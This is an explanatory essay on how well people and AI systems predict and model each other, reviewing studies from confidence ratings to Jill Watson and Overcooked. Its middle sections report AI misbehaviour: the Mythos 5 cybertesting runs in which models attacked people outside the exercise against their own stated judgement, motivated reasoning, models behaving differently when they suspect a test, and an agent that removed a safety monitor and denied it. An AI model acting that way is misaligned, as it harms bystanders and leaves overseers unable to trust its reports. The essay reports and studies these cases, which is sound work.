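Users also have to judge individual answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' confidence, measured as the probability each model internally assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

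Confidence ratings can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. The models' calculations therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached participants.

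Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right, so the size of the overestimate is weak evidence about everyday use. Few participants knew the subjects well enough to catch mistakes. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answer.

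Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, which helps users on average. But a user who can't check an answer still has to judge it by how it reads, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

### Reading a machine as a person

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence closely followed these phrases. This was reasonable, since a colleague's use of such a phrase would normally reflect what the colleague thought. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had told the models which phrase to use, and that the same answer could come with either one. When the researchers considered only the cases where the phrase matched the model's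 own confidence, participants were better at judging the answers.

Expecting an LLM's abilities to go together as they do in humans is a mild form of *anthropomorphism*, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human. People can expect this even if they are sure that an LLM has no inner life, though some users of AI companions do come to believe that theirs cares about them.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto LLMs, expecting tasks that are hard for people to be hard for a model too. Such expectations work well for predicting other people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do arithmetic, because they had to learn arithmetic first, but an LLM learned both from text, in no such order. The same paper credits Dell'Acqua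 and colleagues with the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which describes how GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that looked similar.

It's less clear what people expect from an AI system playing against them. The people in Sohail and colleagues' games thought they were playing another person, so we can't infer from their moves how they would have treated an opponent they knew was an AI.

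### What models say and what they do

Researchers can ask an AI system what it would do, as they could ask a person, but they can also put it in the situation many times and watch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did both after an incident in its own tests.

In July 2026 the UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case it tried to attack people unconnected to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

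In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that case in simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target.

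After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

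The gap between what a model says and what it does depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. This sensitivity to wording is another reason to be careful with what a model says about itself, since two reasonable ways of asking gave different impressions of the same model.

A direct question about harm makes harm the subject, whereas a long task makes finishing the task the subject. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training models to answer the question well may carry over poorly to the task, though they lacked the training details needed to check. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Often, then, the model's stated view never came up, rather than being considered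 and overridden in favor of its goal.

When the researchers asked whether the target was real, the models sometimes gave reasons that made no sense. Mythos 5, for instance, inferred that the target must be an AI agent from a file that a person using AI coding tools could just as easily have. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured concluding that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is completing the task. So even someone who reads a model's reasoning may misunderstand why it acted.

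A model's statements sometimes match its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' probability judgements with their decisions in controlled tasks. For the most capable models, each predicted the other well, even in subjects and with instructions that the researchers had not used to fit their predictions. The result may differ because a short, self-contained decision is much more like a direct question than hours of work towards a difficult goal is. If so, asking a model what it would do is most reliable for short, self-contained decisions, where there is the least need to ask.

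A model's behavior in tests is harder to interpret when the model may suspect it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer model was also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing its alignment, that is, whether it would act as its developers intended. This possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attacks is due to better aims rather than a better ability to spot tests.

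A model that thinks a test isn't real may behave worse in it than it would in actual use. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were made up. A model that doesn't complete an attack may also have held back only because the attack was difficult. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise.

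All these scenarios involved cybersecurity, where models may expect to do things that would be wrong elsewhere. The findings don't show how often the same models would act against their stated judgement when booking travel or managing someone's accounts.

### Do experts do better?

AISI's testers know far more about AI systems than most users do, but the July incident still surprised them. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Predicting a model's behaviour requires understanding both the model and its situation, and the testers were mistaken about both. The institute said it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. Some exercises also had no apparent solution because the testers had set them up incorrectly, and this pushed the models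 towards more extreme attempts.

None of the studies here compares experts with beginners on the same predictions. Hong and Roth's volunteers guessed worse than chance on reversed assumptions even though most were frequent LLM users, but the study had no inexperienced group to compare them with. Expertise in the subject is also different from expertise in AI. A doctor who doesn't know how an LLM works may spot a bad medical answer that would fool an AI researcher.

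Experts can clearly find out more than ordinary users after an incident. Järviniemi and colleagues could rerun the same situation, change one fact at a time and read the models' full reasoning, so they could say how often Mythos 5 would attack and under what conditions. An ordinary user can't do most of this. But such knowledge may soon be out of date. When the researchers reran the incident with Mythos 5.1, it still often attacked, as Mythos 5 had. In the 100 other scenarios, however, Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted an attack, so Mythos 5's record would have been a very poor guide to its behavior.

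## Is the gap growing, and can people's understanding of AI catch up?

The gap is probably growing for ordinary users, because AI systems keep increasing amounts of information about them and change faster than users can follow. It's less clear that it is growing for researchers, who can copy and inspect an AI system in ways that nobody can copy or inspect a person. These judgements are inferred from causes. To measure the gap itself, researchers would have to test people and AI systems in the same way, and repeat the test as models change.

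### Putting both sides on one scale

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparison, because some targets are easier to guess than others. A score that works in both directions is

score = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Accuracy is the share of the other side's answers that a guesser gets right. The baseline is the share they would get right without knowing anything about this particular person or system, for example by always choosing the most common answer. The ceiling is the best that any guesser could do, which is below 100% if the target doesn't always give the same answer. (As with Park's simulations, the ceiling can be higher than the target's own consistency.)

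In an example with invented numbers, Ana and a chatbot each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and then guess each other's answers. The chatbot gets 72 of Ana's answers right. Guessing the most common human answer each time would get 60, and no guesser could expect more than 90 because Ana wavers on some questions. The chatbot's score is the share of the possible improvement over 60 that it achieved, (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.40. Ana gets 74 of the chatbot's answers right, but guessing the most common chatbot answer each time would get 70, and the ceiling is 98 because this chatbot rarely wavers. Her score is (74 − 70) / (98 − 70) = 0.14. Ana guessed more answers correctly, but the chatbot has a better model of her as an individual than she has of it.

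The result depends heavily on the baseline. If both baselines were 50, as in a coin flip, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.50, and the gap would almost disappear. Those scores would also include credit for knowing what people or chatbots are like in general. Either kind of baseline can be reasonable, as long as the same kind is used for both sides.

None of the studies described so far tested both directions on matched tasks. Sohail and colleagues had people and LLMs play the same games, but against a computer program instead of each other. The formula can be applied to results from separate studies, but the comparison isn't fair because Park's simulations drew on a two-hour interview, while Hong and Roth's volunteers had seen one question and one answer. The simulations would score about 0.5, with demographic facts as the baseline and people's own consistency standing in for the ceiling. The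 volunteers would score about 0.16, if the baseline is to assume that GPT-4 repeats its first answer and the ceiling is 100%.

The score could also fall without anyone getting worse at guessing. If new models answer more consistently than old ones, the ceiling on accuracy rises, and a user whose accuracy stays the same will score lower because they are missing more of what they could know.

### What widens the gap

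Horvitz and West worry about AI systems designing other AI systems, among other trends, and TechRadar describes this as already under way. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that developers form a mental model of an LLM by repeatedly training, testing and prompting it. If AI systems do more of this work, people will get less of this practice. Most users never had this knowledge, so experts would be the ones to lose it, but everyone else relies on those experts to notice problems.

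AI systems also increasingly deal with each other. Someone who books a holiday through an AI agent may see the request and the booking but none of the exchange with the airline's agent. Even if they understand their own agent very well, they might not be able to predict the result, because it also depends on the airline's agent.

Horvitz and West's third trend is AI systems that learn about people over a long time. Long-term memory gives the system more information about its user, and it also makes it harder for the user to learn about the system from other people. If an assistant's replies depend on years of stored history, a friend's experience with the same model is a weaker guide to one's own assistant, and so is a published test that started with an empty memory.

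Frequent updates also affect the two sides differently. People change slowly, so most of what a company learned about a customer last year still holds, and the company can give the old records to its new model. The customer's knowledge of the model can go out of date overnight. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues, including Horvitz, showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make a system more accurate but make the person and the system together less accurate. Suppose an assistant is reliable with dates but often wrong about currency conversions, so its user checks only the conversions. The next version gets the conversions right but occasionally gets a date wrong. It makes fewer mistakes, but the user misses them all because he is still checking only the conversions.

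These trends don't guarantee that AI systems will keep getting better at predicting people. More reasoning didn't improve predictions on SimBench, and a long memory can preserve a wrong guess about someone. The gap may therefore widen mostly because people's understanding of AI falls behind.

### Copying and inspecting a model

Researchers can rerun an AI system from the same starting point, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5, but they can't do this with a person, who will remember the previous attempt. Digital twins are one way around this problem, but so far they are poor copies of the people they model.

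Researchers can also use interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the output. This helps with prediction when the internal activity reveals something that the conversation doesn't. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. On LLM-generated conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

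A probe might pick up information that the model holds but never uses. To test whether the model used it, the researchers pushed its internal activity towards one kind of user or the opposite kind, then had GPT-4 match each answer to the kind of user. With 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

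Probes find only what researchers look for, and in this study they looked for four attributes. Kim and colleagues think close inspection of a model's internals is still better when the stakes are high, because the goal is to find every mechanism behind a behaviour, including any a deceptive model wouldn't mention.

### Why better models may be easier to predict

More capable models can also be more consistent, which helps observers understand them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* covers 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, the researchers asked a model 16 questions. The model had to give a probability for some and make a decision for others, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then tested whether they could use a single number,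 the model's apparent degree of belief, to predict its other answers.

For highly capable models it could. The predictions put the model's answers in the right order in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Weaker models were less predictable, partly because the wording of a decision affected them more. They were often less likely to act when a choice was presented as a bet than when the same choice was presented in terms of how bad a mistake would be. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model, so what someone learns about that model from one kind of question is more likely to hold for another.

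The researchers also checked how much they could learn from simply asking the model for a probability. They used a ratio much like the two-way score,

(C₁ − 0.5) / (C₁₅ − 0.5),

where C₁ is the accuracy of predictions based on that one answer and C₁₅ is the accuracy when using all the model's other answers. For the best models the ratio was above 0.9, so a single question captured nearly all the available information.

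But the predictor was a statistical model fitted to hundreds of cases, and a person might do much worse with the same answers. The tasks were also single decisions, and even on these a model could give different assessments of the same case. When two of the models reasoned about one case several times, about half of the variation in their probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. Greater consistency has probably raised the limit on how well people could predict AI systems, but it's much less clear that people's predictions have improved.

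### Published guides to behaviour

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec covers which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, which limits nobody can override, and what the model should do by default. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that it wrote the Spec mainly for people to read, and that it includes specific rules partly to make behaviour more predictable, since specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts".

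In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and dropped most of its detailed style rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

A model that uses judgement can be harder to predict than one that follows rules. If the rule is to ask before deleting any file, the user knows the model will ask. If the model should instead avoid deleting anything the user would miss, the user has to guess which files it will delete. But a rule helps only people who know about it, and only in cases its writers foresaw. In an unexpected situation, a user may find it easier to predict a model that acts like a sensible assistant than one that applies the nearest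 rule literally.

The new guidance on context may matter more than the loss of the style rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want. Users can predict the model from their own wishes if it judges those wishes well, but if it misjudges them, users may not be able to tell why its answers are off. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the guidance as telling the model to use what it knows silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother but removes clues about which parts of an answer came from the user's history.

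Other parts of the revision should make the model more predictable. Users can ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. If someone wants to send an angry email they may later regret, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. A model that followed this rule would be easier to test, since its behavior would depend less on whether it suspected a test.

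Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In Mowshowitz's view it is still based on rules, unlike Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, which emphasises character. If that's right, the October revision may not have changed predictability much. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. This is a weakness in a guide to behaviour, because readers need the most help with hard cases.

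OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, miss unusual situations, or teach a model to do the right thing for the wrong reasons, so that it does something else when circumstances change. The Spec also describes only the model, while people use a product that includes memory, monitoring and other features. So the Spec is more useful for recognising misbehaviour than for predicting it.

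### Models that teach people about themselves

Kim and colleagues want LLMs to help people understand LLMs through conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model infers what a person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to improve the person's mental model of it. They compare it to a good teacher, who explains things without waiting for the right question. For example, they imagine a model trained on a development project's whole history, including its experiments, code changes and discussions, that could point out patterns the developers had missed and suggest what to try next. This is a position paper with hypothetical examples, and it doesn't test the approach.

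The approach would improve people's understanding of AI by first improving the AI's understanding of them. This could be worthwhile, as a patient benefits from a doctor who knows what they have misunderstood. But an AI that can predict which explanation will inform someone may also be able to predict which one will merely satisfy them. Users can't reliably judge an explanation by whether they feel they understand, since GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring success on a real task, such as whether developers find faults faster. They expect even this to be difficult, because each person's replies shape the explanation they get, so no two conversations will be the same.

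The model also has to cooperate. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced LLMs did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a chance for people to catch up. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An AI system's account of itself clearly needs checking against other evidence, though a single incident doesn't make every explanation suspect. As one way to check, Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers could see.

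### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn from a system that is better than they are. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

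The researchers represented each idea as a vector, a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, and searched for vectors that separated the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), a later version of the work, compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible patterns. The researchers kept ideas that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

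The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four improved. Because the solutions were AlphaZero's own choices, the grandmasters had also become better at predicting what it would play. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas explicitly, though it was hard to tell how completely.

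The study had only four participants, all among the best chess players in the world. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The method may not work as well outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and a physicist who could pick the right answer but not explain it would have trouble convincing colleagues.

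Some of what a strong program has learned may also be harder to teach to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers behind its strongest play. People may still be able to learn what the deeper layers represent, since the grandmasters did learn some unfamiliar ideas, but teachers would have fewer familiar concepts to build on.

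### Showing users what the model has inferred

A chatbot's answers may depend on the user's age and income, information that AlphaZero doesn't need about its opponent. Chen and colleagues used their probes to build TalkTuner, a display beside the chat that shows the model's current estimates about the user, with a confidence level for each. The user can correct an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

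Nineteen people asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each tried the plain chatbot, a version that displayed its model of the user, and a version that also let the user change that model. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them and that it was so accurate. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. A woman found she got better answers after setting her gender to male.

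After six turns of conversation, the display was right about users' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants had college degrees, nearly all were under 65, and 11 were women, so guessing "college-educated adult woman" for everyone would have averaged more than 80%. The result isn't a failure, because the chatbot had no information about whom the researchers had recruited, but such a uniform group can't show how well the model distinguishes between people. Averaged over all turns, the display was less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

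A display like this needs to reflect how the model represents the user, more than who the user actually is. In one case the display wrongly showed a man as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. The researchers saw this kind of match between the display and the chatbot's answers several times. A wrong guess on the display can therefore alert users that the answers may be wrong for them too.

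The study mainly recorded what participants noticed and how they felt. It didn't test whether the display helped them predict the chatbot's next answer, which would be the most direct evidence that it narrows the gap. Most participants had a background in science or technology, and the model is now very old. The display could also lead people to misplace their trust. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its picture of them was, but a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad travel advice.

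### What researchers can know and users can't

Probes need access to a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues had that access because LLaMa2Chat is an open model. Outside researchers can usually run a closed commercial model many times, but they can't see its internal activity unless the company lets them. Ordinary users depend on the company to build a display and decide what it shows.

Users do know things about themselves that researchers don't, so they can tell when a model has misjudged their income or what they want from a holiday. Chen and colleagues had not expected the shortened trip, for instance, and learned of it only because a participant tried the setting. Researchers could use similar reports from many users to decide where to look, though a user without a display may never realise there is anything to report.

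Before relying on a capable model for a single decision, users can also borrow a technique from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and ask the model for a probability, preferably in the same conversation, since it may reason differently in a new one. They can tell it when to act, for example by asking for a warning if there is more than a 10% chance of missing a connecting flight. The strongest model in that study kept fairly close to such thresholds. But if a model's estimate is wrong, the user could still miss the flight even when the model applies the threshold correctly.

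## What happens when people and AI systems model each other?

Each side's model of the other affects what the other side sees. Someone who thinks a chatbot is simple will type short commands. The chatbot then has little information to work with and gives a basic answer, which seems to confirm that it is simple. A fuller question might have led to a better answer and changed the person's mind, but they had no reason to ask one.

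*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) sets out a framework for studying such loops, with three elements. *Interpretation* is each side's picture of what the other knows, wants or intends. *Feedback* is what each side says or does in response, which the other can learn from. *Mutuality* means that each side's interpretation shapes its feedback, which then shapes the other side's interpretation. Interpretations can also be nested. A user may have an idea of what the AI has inferred about them, and the AI may represent what the user thinks of it.

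Wang and Goel divide communication into three stages. The AI constructs an interpretation of the user from what they write, the user recognises that interpretation in the AI's reply, and the AI revises it when the user responds. The AI also needs to show the user this revision, or the user may keep trying to correct a mistake the AI has already fixed.

### A misunderstanding on a class forum

Researchers at Georgia Tech built Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant, to answer questions about deadlines and course rules. In week six of one course, a student asked Jill whether the exam would cover the concepts they had applied in the assignments. Jill replied with three questions the student might have meant: whether students could work ahead, what the "JDF specification" was, and whether they could look at online resources. Jill asked the student to post one of these instead.

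In the framework's terms, Jill had constructed a wrong interpretation of the question. The student could recognise this from the three suggestions, and could also guess that Jill had better information about the course rules than about the content of the exam. If the student then asked which units to study, an assistant that could revise its interpretation would drop its guesses about rules and reply that it now took the question to be about what to study, so that the student could check the new interpretation.

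Jill couldn't do this because it chose from answers that the researchers had prepared using the syllabus, and it didn't learn from students' replies. The student could still repair the misunderstanding by learning which wording Jill could match.

### Jill Watson's semester

The exchange comes from *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran Jill for ten weeks in an online course that had 376 students by the end, and didn't tell the students how it worked. In six surveys, one every two weeks, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable they found Jill. The researchers kept 1,132 responses, all from students who had asked Jill questions or read other people's exchanges with it.

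Students' ratings of Jill fell below their initial expectations once they had seen it in action. After that, likeability stayed about the same, but ratings of humanlikeness and intelligence seem to have partly recovered, rising by about a third of a standard deviation by the fourth survey after the initial one. Jill hadn't improved, so perhaps the students had learned what to ask it. But the number of usable responses also fell over this period, from 201 to 164, so disappointed students dropping out of the surveys could explain some of the recovery.

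The researchers also tested whether students' language reflected their opinion of Jill, by comparing what each student wrote with the ratings they gave next. Students who used longer words, or more distinct words in a post, rated Jill lower on all three scales. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would write more elaborately to an assistant they thought was intelligent. They suggest that complicated questions may have led to bad answers, which lowered the ratings.

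Ratings were higher when Jill's replies were closer in meaning to the questions, though this may simply be because students liked relevant answers. A positive tone was associated with higher ratings for intelligence and likeability, while more varied posts were associated only with higher ratings for humanlikeness. The researchers also report that students who wrote more readable questions thought better of Jill. However, they measured readability with the Coleman-Liau index, on which a higher score means harder text. Unless they reversed the scale, the result means that students who wrote less readable questions thought better of Jill.

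Together with the week and each student's usual post length, these features accounted for 85% to 95% of the variation in ratings, which is unusually high for survey answers. These figures measure how well the statistical models fitted the data used to build them, and the models might do much worse with new students. If the method also works for new people, an assistant could tell from a user's messages that they expect too much of it, and correct that expectation before it fails them. The assistant would then have a model of the user's model of it. Users would need something like TalkTuner's display to see the assistant's model of them.

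### When the AI gets someone wrong

Users can correct an AI's mistake about them only if they recognise it. Wang and Goel describe a study in which researchers interviewed 20 college students and surveyed another 198. The researchers prepared descriptions of the students' personalities, some of them deliberately wrong, and showed each student one that had supposedly been inferred by an AI.

Some of the students interviewed thought the wrong descriptions must contain some truth, some blamed themselves for the errors, and others forgave the AI. In the survey, students' prior knowledge of AI affected how much a wrong description changed their trust in the AI.

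This is a problem for the framework's third stage, because a user who accepts a wrong description gives the AI no reason to revise it. Errors about personality may be unusually hard to notice, since most people can find something true in most descriptions of themselves, whereas a student given the wrong exam date will soon find out.

### Sharing a kitchen with an AI agent

Jill's students could take their time, but people working alongside an AI agent may have to interpret it while doing something else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a version of the video game Overcooked. A person and an agent running on GPT-4o mini each controlled a chef in a cramped kitchen, making burgers to order under a time limit.

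One version of the agent had a theory-of-mind feature that, at regular intervals, produced a short description of the person's habits, such as which orders they tackled first, and the agent used this to adjust its plans. The other version lacked this feature. Each participant played three games with each version. The researchers also split participants into four groups, in which messages could go both ways, only from the person, only from the agent, or not at all.

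Among the 68 participants whose data the researchers kept, the feature made no significant difference to a team's best score. In the group without messages, the average best score was 181 with the feature and 177 without it. In the group where only people could send messages, it was 169 with the feature and 176 without it. When the agent's partner was a simple program, the feature had raised the average score from 116 to 136. Perhaps people adapted well enough to either agent that the agent didn't need to adapt to them.

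People did feel better understood by the agent with the feature, by about a third of a standard deviation, although nobody had told them which agent had it. Their sense of understanding the agent rose about half as much. Most said they felt understood when the agent's work complemented theirs instead of repeating it. So an AI's model of someone can make them feel understood without helping the pair get more done.

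The teams that could send messages both ways had the lowest scores. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and participants said messaging added to their workload. They preferred to watch what the agent did. But each group had only 16 to 18 people, and messages might be much more useful in a task without a time limit.

### Does a better model of the other side help?

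There is better evidence that people benefit from modelling the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone answered 55.5% correctly. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o added 24 percentage points and working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B added 16, even though Llama alone answered only 39% correctly.

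The researchers also scored people's messages for signs of reasoning about what the AI knew. People with higher scores did better when working with the AI but no better when working alone. When someone's score rose from one moment to the next, the AI's replies tended to improve. This is a correlation, and a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's knowledge.

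Being able to reply seems to matter too. Riedl and Weidmann looked at another dataset, in which 1,621 people worked either alone or with an AI's recommendation and explanation, which they couldn't discuss with the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. But in the conversations, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. The two datasets used different tasks and AI systems, so the chance to reply may not explain the whole difference.

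Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the AI but that models don't yet adapt to people. Their evidence is indirect. Each person's gain from the AI was fairly consistent across questions, and the researchers would expect less regular results if both partners were adapting to each other. The two models they studied are no longer current and don't represent what an assistant with a long memory might do.

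Improving AI systems' models of people has had mixed results. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that raise models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. All four were applied to Llama-3.1-8B, but only three could be applied to GPT-4o. In simulated conversations, none of the methods significantly improved maths, coding or document editing. Some improved emotional support, according to automated ratings, but two of them made Llama's support less safe and ethical.

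Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a personal problem, such as stress at work, and rank the replies from different versions of a model. People ranked the versions with better theory of mind slightly higher on average, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the ordinary models may already have been good enough for most of these conversations, or that methods designed for tests about fictional characters don't help much with a real person whose needs change as they talk.

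A model of the user may be more useful when it records specific details. *TOM-SWE* (2025) describes a coding agent with a separate component that models each user by turning past conversations into concrete constraints, such as preferred tools and coding style. The paper reports that the agent solved more tasks and worked better with users across two benchmarks and a study with professional developers. It also reports that retrieving old conversations was often not enough, because the agent had to work out what they implied for the current task.

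### When the two sides want different things

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI had the same goal. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents whose goals partly conflicted with the user's, including a hiring manager negotiating a salary and a sales agent with a reason to hide a product's drawbacks. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with simulated users, then repeated the scenarios with 290 people.

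In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the most influence, but with real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning. In the sales scenario, an LLM judge rated the agent more truthful when it showed its reasoning, but people rated it less truthful. The researchers think showing reasoning can make conflicting aims more obvious. If so, people were right to become more suspicious, and their lower ratings might mean they understood the agent better.

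The study's statistical method estimates the relative strength of effects but doesn't test whether each could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 290 people counted as low in agreeableness, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of that trait. Still, the contrast with the simulations is a reason to be cautious about studies that use only simulated users.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues generated 23,400 conversations in which LLMs played both the user and the assistant, and labelled each message by whether it treated either side as having thoughts, feelings or wishes. About 34% of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant this way, though the definition is broad and includes asking "What do you think?"

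Assistants followed users' lead more than the reverse. After a user's message treated the assistant as having a mind, the assistant was 10.9 percentage points more likely to present itself as having one. The effect in the other direction was 2.1 points. Part of the difference may come from ordinary questions and answers, since asking for someone's opinion invites a reply beginning "I think".

The researchers also told some assistants to be sycophantic by putting the user's comfort first and going along with them. These assistants much more often presented themselves as having a mind, but the simulated users hardly responded. Yan and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that sycophancy is safe for real people, and cite the earlier comparison by Cohen and colleagues.

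The results also depended on which LLM played the user. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 24 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. This gap suggests that the experiment measures how these models act out a role at least as much as it measures how anxious people behave. Yan and colleagues offer the findings as hypotheses to test with people.

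### Is it really mutual?

According to Yin and colleagues, people interpret an AI by attributing mental states to it that it doesn't have, while the AI only makes statistical predictions. Calling this "mutual theory of mind" could suggest that each side understands the other in the same way.

Yin and colleagues still favour the framework, and they cite the kitchen experiment to suggest that pretending an AI has theory of mind may hinder collaboration. The experiment supports this claim only weakly, because the lowest scores came from teams with two-way messages and the theory-of-mind feature made no significant difference to scores.

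The framework also doesn't require the two sides to have the same kind of model. Wang and Goel write of AI systems with a "ToM-like capability", and their three stages require only that each side can form an interpretation, act on it and revise it after feedback. A statistical model can do all three. People don't always attribute minds to AI systems, either. Someone who checks a chatbot's dates because they have noticed it often gets them wrong is also predicting its behaviour from past examples.

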